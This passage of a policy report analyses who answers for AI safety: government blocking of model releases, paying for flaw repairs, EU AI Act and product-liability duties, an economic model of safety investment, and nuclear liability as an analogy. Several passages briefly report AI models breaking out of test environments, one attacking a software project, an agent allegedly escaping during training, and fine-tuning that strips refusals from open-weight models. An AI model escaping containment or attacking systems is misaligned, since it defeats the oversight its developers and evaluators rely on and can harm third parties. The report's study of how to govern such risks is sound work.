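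There is a reasonable case for such a power, because a developer that earns money from a model should not be the only judge of whether it is safe to release, and a dangerous model could do a lot of damage while Congress debates a law. But the June order was a poor way to use it. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Congress questioned an official, so it partly acted as a forum in Bovens's sense, but it is hard to judge a decision whose reasons are secret.

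By replacing the developer's decision with its own, the government also took on some of the responsibility. If an attacker had used a flaw that a partner would have found with Mythos 5 during those two weeks, the government would have contributed to the harm by removing the tool. However, US law generally protects officials' policy decisions from negligence claims. In practice, the loss was probably limited because the order did not cover Mythos Preview.

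### Who should pay for the repairs

One view is that owners were always responsible for repairing flaws in their software. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Anthropic created neither, and an attacker could have found them at any time. Telling an owner about such a flaw privately, with a suggested repair, is a useful service.

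The opposing view is that AI developers made the repairs urgent. Flaws that only a few experts could find were often safe to leave for years, until cheap AI let many more people find them. Anthropic also chooses how many projects to scan. It could reply that competitors would soon have built similar models, but Thompson rejects this excuse. If anything, that prospect is a reason for all the developers to share the cost.

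Both views overlook differences between owners. A company that sells software can include repairs in its price, but a volunteer who gives code away earns nothing from it, and open-source licences usually disclaim responsibility for defects. Manufacturers that put free code into their products profit from it and can afford to maintain it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already places responsibility on manufacturers and largely exempts volunteers who don't sell their software. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours. From December 2027, they will also have to deal with flaws in the components they use.

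Most of the funding so far has come as credits for free use of AI models. In March, seven AI and software businesses, including Anthropic and OpenAI, announced $12.5 million in grants, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). In April, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits and gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Maintainers can use credits to help draft repairs, but credits don't pay for the time they spend checking them.

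The repairs would not be very expensive by the standards of the AI industry. If each took 20 hours at $100 an hour, both of which are guesses, fixing all 5,087 reported flaws would cost about $10 million. That is more than twice Anthropic's cash donation in April but a tenth of the credits it offered. Even with more money, a project cannot quickly find or train people who understand a 20-year-old program, so shared staff may help more than grants to individual projects. In June about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, launched Akrites, a joint team that handles security reports for critical open-source projects.

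The fairest arrangement is probably for each party to pay for the work it controls. AI developers should pay to check their findings and draft repairs, and should compensate volunteer maintainers for work that arrives faster than they can handle. Manufacturers should pay to get the repairs into their products and onto customers' devices. Developers' payments are currently voluntary, so a maintainer who relies on that money this year has no claim to it next year.

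## European law on models that other companies build on

AI developers and the volunteers who maintain software generally have no legal duty to support each other's safety work, but the European Union (EU) has created such duties for companies that build products on other companies' models. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, gives separate duties to the company that supplies a model, the company that builds a product on it and the organisation that uses the product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, determines who must compensate people injured by a defective product.

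The AI Act applies to any company that puts models or AI systems on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### Three roles in the AI Act

Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that puts a model or an AI system on the market under its own name. A model's provider is usually its developer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers.

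| Role | In the hospital example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Model provider** | The developer of the general-purpose model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and summarise the training data. For the most advanced models, also test them, limit severe risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. |
| **System provider** | The company that turns the model into a treatment adviser | If the system is high-risk, manage its risks, make it accurate and robust, and design it so that people can oversee it. |
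| **Deployer** | The hospital | If the system is high-risk, follow its instructions, put competent people in charge of overseeing it and report serious incidents. |

The heavier duties for model providers apply to models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission, the EU's executive body, can also classify other models as having systemic risk.

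A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use is on a list that includes hiring, education and sorting emergency calls. A company might try to avoid the duties for high-risk systems by prohibiting such uses in its terms of service. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, a disclaimer alone is not enough if the company's other materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

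### Which duties apply now

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections contain most of the rules that connect a system provider with its suppliers and deployers.

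| Duty | Who owes it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inform companies that build on a model | Model provider | In force since August 2, 2025. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. |
| Limit severe risks and report serious incidents | Provider of a model with systemic risk | The same |
| Agree in writing on the information and access that suppliers will give | Provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers | Postponed to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
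| Help a company that has turned a system into a high-risk one | The original system provider | Postponed to the same dates |
| Put competent people in charge of oversight | Deployer of a high-risk system | Postponed to the same dates |

Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. High-risk systems that are already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

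For the next year, the Act mostly regulates the companies that supply models, though deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). A hospital could probably meet that duty with a training course and still give its doctors too little time to check an AI system's recommendations.

### When changing a model makes a company its provider

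Many companies fine-tune a model before they sell a product based on it. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose a developer used 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model. Another company would become a provider if it modified the model using more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that fine-tuned the model with 10²² operations, one six-thousandth of the original amount, would be far below the limit.

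If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In this example that is a sixth of the normal limit, so a company planning a very large modification has a good reason to ask the developer for the figure.

A company that crosses the limit has to document only its own changes. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the company must also notify the European Commission and must assess and reduce severe risks. The Commission expects few companies to reach the limit at present.

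The one-third test works poorly for models whose weights are public. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, usually with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original. That person would add greatly to the danger without becoming a provider under the test. The Commission could still argue that the change significantly increased the systemic risk, because the test is only indicative and the guidelines are not legally binding. But a company that had relied on the published threshold could reasonably object.

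The original developer keeps more of the responsibility. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence don't have to write technical documentation or give information to companies that build on it. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, or licences that restrict commercial use or require large companies to get separate permission. The Commission justifies its one-third test partly by saying the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. That reasoning suggests the developer should foresee small and common ones, such as removing refusals. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model, but this would do little about copies people have already downloaded.

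### How companies must support each other's safety work

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires model providers to give system providers enough information that they can understand a model's capabilities and limitations well and meet their own legal duties. This information must include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, instructions for integrating it and a description of its training data. Model providers must also document their tests and the results, but this document is for regulators, and the Act does not entitle system providers to see it.

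A system provider that receives too little information can complain to the European Commission, whose *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains the procedure. The complaint is confidential but not anonymous. A small company whose whole product runs on one developer's model may hesitate to file one.

The postponed rules on suppliers in the European Commission's *Article 25* go further, requiring the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model, tool, service or component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the supplier will give. The rules exempt people who publish free and open-source tools, such as the volunteers who maintain FatFs, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models with open licences.

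Article 25 also makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then hand over documentation, explain the system's known limitations and how it fails, and allow access for testing. It doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Cautious companies will probably put that condition in every contract, which would leave the new provider with all of a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to meet them.

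CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a study from a Brussels research centre, observes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles the Act defines. In the testing failures of 2026, for example, the rule on written terms would probably not have applied to either Irregular or JFrog. Irregular tested models but did not supply a part of any high-risk system, and JFrog's software was part of a barrier inside OpenAI's test environment.

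The duty to report incidents is broader. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks, as serious incidents even if nobody is hurt. An incident like the Hugging Face breach would therefore fit the EU's definition better than California's, which covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. But the report goes to regulators, and the duty does not require a developer to warn the victim or other developers that use the same contractor.

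### The code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how model providers can meet their duties under the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties bind every model provider.

A company that signs the code can better predict how it will be regulated, because the Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the code. The Commission may also reduce a signatory's fine because of commitments it has carried out. A company that refuses to sign has to show that it complies another way, such as by comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the code creates a presumption that a company meets its legal duties. Under the Commission's guidelines,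 however, that presumption applies only to companies that follow official European standards, which don't exist yet.

The safety chapter requires signatories to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. They must test a model as people might use it, for example as an agent with tools, and outside evaluators play a key part. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must restrict the model or not release it. But the company largely decides which risks are acceptable, and Gardhouse and colleagues worry that so much discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents.

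The code still binds a developer more firmly than a policy like Anthropic's. Anthropic can change its Responsible Scaling Policy with its board's approval, but not the code. The European Commission can also question the company about both the code and the law. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, that is €600 million, whereas SB 53 allows $1 million per violation. The Commission says it will generally try technical discussions with a company before using these powers.

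The first list of signatories to the code of practice, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. The large Chinese developers were not on the list. The Commission said in 2026 that most of the relevant providers had signed.

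### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Fines under the AI Act do not go to victims. People who want compensation will have to rely mainly on the revised Product Liability Directive and each country's negligence law, because the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

The directive imposes strict liability for defective products and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence that the injured person needs. If a company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered, so a breach of the AI Act could help an injured person win.

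Component makers are liable too if their component was defective and made the whole product defective. A component can be software or a connected digital service, so a model that a product uses over the internet could count as one. A component maker is not liable if it shows that the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the product maker's instructions.

If several companies are liable, the injured person can recover the whole loss from any of them. Suppose a patient's loss is €1 million, and a court would assign 70% of it to the product's maker and 30% to the model's developer. The patient can collect the full €1 million from the developer, which then has to recover €700,000 from the product's maker. If the maker is bankrupt, the developer bears that share too. The victim doesn't have to work out each company's share, which solves much of the problem of many hands for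 them, but the richest company may pay for a mistake that was mostly another company's.

Companies cannot use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, but they can agree among themselves who will pay in the end. A product maker can also waive its claim against a small software supplier, which protects start-ups from ruinous claims by large customers.

The directive protects people, not businesses, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and the loss of private data. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its product is liable for the result.

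### An agent without its human reviewer

Suppose that Cedar, a developer, sells access to a model with systemic risk. Cedar's safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, relies on a person reviewing any important decision before it takes effect. Another company, Maple, uses the model to build an agent that sorts emergency calls by urgency, and puts the agent on the EU market in January 2027. An ambulance service buys the agent but is short of staff, so it stops reviewing the calls that the agent rates as minor. The agent rates a call about a heart attack as minor, the ambulance arrives late, and the patient suffers lasting injury.

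| What happened to the assumption | Under the AI Act | Under the Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| **Cedar never told Maple about it.** | Cedar probably broke its duty to explain the model's limitations, which already applies. | The missing warning may make the model defective. The patient can sue Cedar, Maple or both. |
| **Cedar told Maple, but Maple left it out of the agent's instructions.** | Maple probably breaks no rule for high-risk systems. The rules don't apply yet, and they will generally exempt an agent that is already on the market. | The agent is probably defective. Cedar can argue that the fault lies in Maple's product. |
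| **The ambulance service knew and ignored it.** | The service probably breaks no duty to oversee the agent, because the same exemption covers deployers. | The agent may still be defective if Maple should have expected this and made the review easy to skip. |

If the accident happened in the spring of 2027, the ambulance service would not have broken the Act's rules on human oversight, even though it made the decision that removed the protection. The same would probably be true in 2028, unless Maple had significantly changed the agent's design after the rules started to apply. The patient could not sue the ambulance service under the directive either, because it didn't make the product. A claim against it would depend on national law, which generally requires proof of carelessness.

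Maple's legal position depends heavily on the agent's design. If the agent only displays a reminder that staff should check its ratings, a court could reasonably find that Maple should have expected a busy service to ignore it. Maple would have a much better defence if the agent could not downgrade a call until a dispatcher confirmed the rating. If the court finds the agent defective, the ambulance service's failure to check the ratings does not reduce what Maple owes the patient.

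Cedar would probably point to a contract in which Maple promised to ensure human review and accepted all liability. That contract may let Cedar recover its money from Maple, but it is no defence against the patient's claim. Cedar's better argument is that a model can be safe enough to sell as a component even if it is not safe to use alone, provided that Cedar says so clearly. This argument is weaker if Cedar knew that its customers often skipped the review but still relied on that review in its own safety case.

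Neither law expressly requires Cedar to check that the review takes place. As the provider of a model with systemic risk, Cedar does have to assess risks from the model's use, and the Commission could argue that this includes testing an assumption that Cedar's safety case depends on. But the Act defines systemic risks as large-scale ones, and a risk from one ambulance service's staffing would probably not qualify.

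### Why weak rules for one company can reduce safety

If the law makes Maple responsible for the finished product, Cedar may spend less on safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines this possibility with a mathematical model. A general-purpose developer first brings a technology to some level of safety. A specialist company then adapts it for a particular market and can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product, and each pays for the safety it adds. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

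In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety and a company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If Cedar and Maple split the revenue evenly and Cedar reaches safety level *a* before Maple raises it to *b*, their profits are:

- Cedar: *b*/2 − *a*²
- Maple: *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, because any further safety would cost it more than it would earn. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5. The table shows the equations' results under different rules.

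| Rule | Cedar's safety level | Final safety level | Cedar's profit | Maple's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Maple must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Cedar must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Cedar must reach 0.5 and Maple must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the product would reach 0.5. A rule that Maple must reach 0.49 lets Cedar stop investing. Cedar saves its entire safety cost of 0.0625 and loses only 0.005 in revenue, because the law requires Maple to do nearly all the work Cedar stops doing. Maple still makes a tiny profit, so it stays in the market. With an even split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and near the bottom of that range the product is almost a quarter less safe than without the rule.

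Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum for the specialist reduces safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as both get a share. The range of harmful rules is wider when the developer takes a larger share. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety in this way.

In the last row, both companies earn more than they would without regulation, and the product is twice as safe. An informal promise could not have achieved this because, once Cedar had invested, Maple would have earned more by adding only 0.25. Under a binding rule, each company can invest knowing that the other must too. Alder and Birch faced the same problem when deciding whether to pause, except that Cedar and Maple are partners. The problem also gives AI companies a commercial reason to ask for regulation.

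These results depend on strong assumptions. The model treats safety as a single number, so Maple can always make up for what Cedar leaves undone. But some faults in an AI model are very hard for customers to find or repair, and a developer that neglected them could do more damage than the table suggests. On the other hand, a developer that sells one AI model to thousands of companies is unlikely to abandon safety because of a weak rule in one industry. The model also assumes that everyone obeys the rules and that customers pay for safety. It leaves out lawsuits, although the Product Liability Directive gives Cedar a further reason to keep investing in safety.

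Laufer and his colleagues did not measure the effect of any actual law, as he acknowledges in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026). Their work is good evidence that weak rules for one company can backfire, but it cannot show how often this happens.

Until December 2027 the AI Act resembles the third row, because its duties fall mainly on developers. In the economic model, this is better than no rules and worse than regulating both companies. The danger will come later, if the standards for high-risk systems are undemanding and the Commission doesn't enforce the developers' duties strictly. Wang and colleagues would put more weight on rules for particular uses because they think rules for general-purpose models tend to be broad but shallow. Their concern supports writing demanding rules for uses, which the economic model also favours, but it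 is a weak reason to exempt developers.

### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The Commission may soon have to decide how strictly to enforce the developers' duties. By mid-October 2026, after the break-ins during testing, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. On December 4, Bloomberg reported, as relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

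Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in a European Commission (2025) consultation, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Another provision exempts research, testing and development before release. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since a laboratory should not need a regulator's approval for every experiment with a model it may never sell.

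But there are also good arguments that the Act applies during development. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and limit risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. It would be strange to impose that duty and then exempt the whole period of development. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, and they can learn this before release.

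The exemption for testing before release also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". A developer could argue that it meant to run a simulation, and that an accidental internet connection did not make it a real-world test. That argument would not work for a test like AISI's, in which the evaluator deliberately gave the models internet access. At least one of the models had also already been released. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, before the model attacked a software project in AISI's July test. Whether the model was then on the EU market depends partly on where those partners were.

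The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that the developer never releases, which may be true of the research model in Irregular's tests. It is much weaker for a model that the developer was about to sell, because the safety tests were part of preparing it for the market. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

Timing is another difficulty. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2, 2026, after the known break-ins, so the companies could argue that it cannot punish earlier conduct. The Commission could still examine how they test models now and order changes. It could also investigate the September episode in California's complaint, in which an OpenAI agent allegedly escaped during training, though the research exemption might apply there too.

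Even if the Commission wins both arguments, its powers over these tests apply only to developers. The Act has no separate role for an evaluator, so a contractor that left a network open would answer to the developer that hired it, under their contract, and the developer would answer to the Commission.

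## Nuclear power, where one operator answers for its suppliers

Nuclear regulators use a similar chain of responsibility. A nuclear power station depends on many firms to design, make and repair its parts, but the operator licensed to run it has the main responsibility for safety. A separate rule makes operators and their insurers pay for nearly all the harm an accident does to the public, even if a supplier caused it.

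### Delegating work without delegating responsibility

Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), the licensee has the prime responsibility for safety throughout a facility's life, and this responsibility "cannot be delegated". Designers, manufacturers and contractors also have legal and professional responsibilities, but the licensee must verify that their designs and equipment are good enough. A company cannot avoid this responsibility by running a facility without a licence.

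Each country decides whether to adopt these principles. The United States has had binding rules on the subject since 1970, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now enforces them. Under *Appendix B to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations, an operator may hire contractors to set up and run its quality programme, but it "shall retain responsibility" for it.

The NRC took the same approach to third-party evidence in October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that companies may support a licence application with test data from government demonstration programmes. The applicant remains responsible for meeting every requirement and must identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and its own plant that could affect safety.

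### How an operator checks its suppliers

An operator can reasonably answer for other firms' work only if it can inspect that work and refuse it. Suppose it needs a valve for a reactor's cooling system. Appendix B requires roughly these steps:

1. **Assess the supplier.** The operator looks for evidence that the firm can do the work. The NRC may check this assessment. The NRC's *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)* lists a 2009 inspection of how a Texas operator had judged whether Toshiba was qualified to supply a reactor design.
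2. **Put the requirements in the order.** The operator specifies what the valve must withstand. Where necessary, it also obliges the supplier and any subcontractors to run quality programmes of their own.
3. **Inspect the work.** The inspector must be someone other than the person who did the work. The operator can set hold points, which are stages that the supplier may not pass until the operator's representative agrees.
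4. **Check the paperwork before installation.** Documents showing that the valve meets the requirements must be at the plant before anyone installs or uses it.
5. **Deal with a bad part.** The operator must keep a faulty valve away from good ones and tell the organisations affected. It then rejects the valve, repairs it or accepts it under a documented procedure.
6. **Keep records and audit them.** Inspection records must identify the inspector, the result and what anyone did about a fault. The auditors cannot have direct responsibility for the work they audit. After a significant fault, the operator must find the cause and prevent a repeat.

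The people who check quality also need enough independence from cost and schedule concerns to raise problems. In an example from an NRC presentation, the quality plan for Fermi 3, a planned reactor in Michigan, gives inspectors the authority and the responsibility to stop unsafe work.

These steps would have assigned the task that apparently nobody did in Irregular's tests. Anthropic could still have hired Irregular, but before starting a run it would have needed evidence that the network was sealed. Anthropic's August practices require something similar, but Anthropic can waive them, whereas a nuclear operator cannot waive Appendix B on its own. The extra checks would take time, and evaluators have little time before a model's release.

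### Who pays after an accident

Nuclear law has a rule called channelling, which directs claims to the operator regardless of who caused the accident. This rule is separate from the operator's responsibility for safety, which does not automatically make the operator liable for every accident. In most countries with such laws, victims can sue only the operator and don't have to prove that it was careless, so they don't have to work out whether a valve, the reactor's design or the crew was at fault. The EU's Product Liability Directive instead lets victims choose among the liable companies.

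The United States gets a similar result through insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a victim can in principle sue a supplier, but operators must have coverage that extends to anyone liable for the accident, so that coverage pays the claim either way. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, last updated in 2025, gives the current coverage amounts.

| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
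|---|---|---|
| **Private insurance** | $500 million for each site | The operator's insurers, in return for premiums that averaged about $1.5 million per site in 2025 |
| **Shared pool** | Up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion in total | All the operators in the pool, after an accident |
| **Surcharge** | Up to about $7.9 million more per reactor, or $750 million in total | The same operators |
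| **Anything above that** | No fixed amount | Congress decides whether to provide more |

The first three layers add up to about $16.3 billion, which is also the cap on what the industry has to pay. Federal backing beyond the cap is uncertain, because Congress has committed only to considering further relief. Government support for small reactors has been firmer. An older NRC document describes a federal indemnity of up to $500 million for those below 100 megawatts.

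After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, though the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003. A much worse accident could exhaust the money. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, or well over $100 billion. Part of that is for dismantling the plant, which Price-Anderson insurance wouldn't cover, but the rest would still far exceed the American cap.

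### A defective valve

Suppose a supplier delivers a valve with a hidden crack and the operator's inspectors miss it. The valve later fails, and the resulting release of radiation does $3 billion of damage outside the plant.

| | The operator | The supplier |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must prevent it?** | It must assess the supplier, inspect the valve and check the documents. | It must meet the terms of the order and follow its own quality programme. |
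| **Who must explain it?** | It must find the cause, keep records and answer to the NRC. | It must answer the operator's auditors and any NRC inspectors. |
| **Who must pay the public?** | Its insurers pay $500 million. It shares the other $2.5 billion with all the operators in the pool. | It normally pays nothing. |

The second layer is split equally among all the large reactors (Congressional Research Service, 2025), which comes to about $26 million each in this example. A company with two reactors across the country would therefore pay about $53 million because of a valve it never bought. The operator that installed the valve would owe the same amount per reactor, though it would also lose its plant.

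This gives operators a reason to care about each other's safety. After the Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates its members' plants. But the equal shares weaken the link between an operator's own carelessness and what it pays.

### Whether shielded suppliers take less care

The main objection to channelling is that it protects the company that made the mistake. If the valve maker saved $10,000 by skipping a test, it would keep the saving and pay none of the $3 billion.

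The operator can put pressure on a supplier by rejecting its parts, buying elsewhere or demanding compensation under their contract. This works well for ordinary valves but less well for a complete reactor design, because the few companies that sell one can refuse to accept liability.

Regulators can also supervise suppliers directly. In 2018 the NRC inspected Hayward-Tyler, a Vermont company that makes safety-related pumps. Suppliers of important parts must report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard.

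The NRC may soon weaken this protection. In July 2026 it proposed quality rules that companies could choose instead of Appendix B. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) says the alternative would remove the agency's oversight of suppliers "when appropriate", and that the change would support innovation and a more flexible supply chain. The public had until August 31 to comment (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026), and the agency does not appear to have issued a final version by late November. If it adopts the change, operators will have to do more of the checking themselves, while suppliers keep their protection from victims' claims.

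Defenders of channelling also argue that if every supplier were liable, each would need insurance against the same accident. Many small firms couldn't afford it and would leave the industry, and a victim who sued one of them might find that it couldn't pay. This is a good reason to have victims claim from the operator, but a weaker reason to stop the operator from recovering some of the money from a careless supplier afterwards.

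India tried that compromise. Its 2010 liability law made the operator pay victims first but let it claim against a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident. Many Indians were reluctant to protect foreign companies because they remembered the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people. World Nuclear News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill* describes the operator's right to claim against suppliers as out of line with international practice. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* calls suppliers' exposure to these claims a key reason foreign reactor companies hesitated to enter India.

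The 2010 law was probably not the only reason. The Fukushima accident made nuclear power less popular a year later, and the American reactor company Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. Russia's state nuclear company kept building reactors in India under the law. Nobody knows whether the law made suppliers more careful, because India has had no major nuclear accident to test it.

In December 2025 India replaced the law with the SHANTI Act. Sharma (2026) explains in *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability* that the new act removes the operator's automatic right to claim against a supplier for defective equipment, though the operator can still negotiate such a right in its contract. The act also doubles the highest cap on an operator's liability to 30 billion rupees, a little over $300 million, but stops victims from suing the operator under other laws. Sharma expects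 the caps to be grossly inadequate in a moderate or major accident.

*Back in Play*, from the American think tank CSIS, says US companies can now compete to supply India's reactors. The Indian lawyers Suman and Nayar note continuing concern about suppliers' reduced accountability. An operator that badly wants a foreign reactor may well give up its right to compensation to get one. AI developers could face a similar choice with evaluators, because a small testing firm might stop testing the most dangerous models if it risked ruinous claims.

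### Proposals to apply the model to AI

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare AI development with four other fields and find nuclear energy the closest parallel. Both industries could cause more harm than they could pay for. They suggest that a federal body certify how developers manage and document risks, with a cap on liability to encourage developers to take part. They also argue that developers should remain responsible for harm that other people do with their models, just as nuclear operators are liable when inadequate security lets a third party cause harm.

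That precedent is narrower than the proposal. The comparison works for a stolen model or one that escapes during a test. It works less well when a customer misuses a model, because a developer invites customers in, while a nuclear operator is supposed to keep intruders out. The voluntary part of the proposal also differs from nuclear power, where an operator can't run a plant without a licence and insurance. A developer that doubts a court would ever hold it liable has little reason to accept inspections in exchange for a cap on liability.

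Kierans and colleagues also warn against relying on paperwork. They cite research that found Japanese officials and companies overlooked uncomfortable knowledge before Fukushima while following formal procedures. A developer could likewise collect a signed form from every evaluator without checking a network.

Cristian Trout's more detailed 2024 proposal would make developers of the most advanced models strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and require them to buy insurance. He expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation. Trout has since joined the AI Underwriting Company, which would probably benefit from compulsory insurance.

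Either scheme would need people who can check a developer's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes accredited private auditors with access to confidential information, and a separate body to supervise them. It defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, the two highest aren't feasible yet, and only the highest could rule out serious deception by the developer. The paper also recommends that governments settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. Such requests suggest that developers might struggle to buy insurance even if a law required it.

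### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

In nuclear power, the company that runs the reactor is liable, and the company that designed it is protected as a supplier. Copying this rule literally would make the hospital pay for the treatment adviser's errors and shield the model's developer. The AI proposals reverse the roles, which is sensible because a developer usually knows more about its model than a hospital does and can pay more. But this means nuclear law supports the proposals less than it first seems to. It fits best when a developer tests its own model or uses it internally, because the developer is then both designer and operator.

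The nuclear model is easier to apply to AI because there are few leading developers, so a regulator could supervise each of them closely. A shared pool makes sense for losses that are rare but too large for one company, and it would give Alder a financial reason to worry about Birch's safety. However, six developers would have to promise $2.5 billion each to match the nuclear industry's $15 billion pool. Several developers may also fail at once, as happened when Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all used Irregular. Insurers have decades of experience with reactors, but would have only a few months with each AI model before its developer replaced it.

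A liability cap is harder to justify for AI than for nuclear power. Congress limited nuclear liability partly to attract private investment, which the leading AI companies have had little trouble finding. A cap might still be a fair exchange for strict liability and compulsory insurance, but taxpayers or victims would bear any loss above it.

Nobody in the United States needs a licence to train an advanced AI model. The IAEA's principle that an operator is responsible even without a licence could still apply to AI developers, but it would be difficult to enforce. The NRC can refuse to let an uninsured plant run, whereas an AI developer might treat a fine for being uninsured as a business cost.

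A reactor also stays in one place, so investigators can usually tell which plant released the radiation. Copies of an AI model run in many data centres, and anyone can modify a model whose weights are public. If an attacker used three companies' models, a rule that only the responsible developer pays would first lead to a dispute over which company was responsible.

The nuclear approach is least suited to third parties that the developer never chose. A nuclear operator can reject a supplier's valve, but Anthropic cannot inspect a foreign DNA company or make the maintainer of FatFs repair a flaw. A law could still make the developer pay for an AI-assisted biological attack, but if the law copied the nuclear rule in full, it would also protect from liability a DNA supplier that had shipped the DNA without screening the order.
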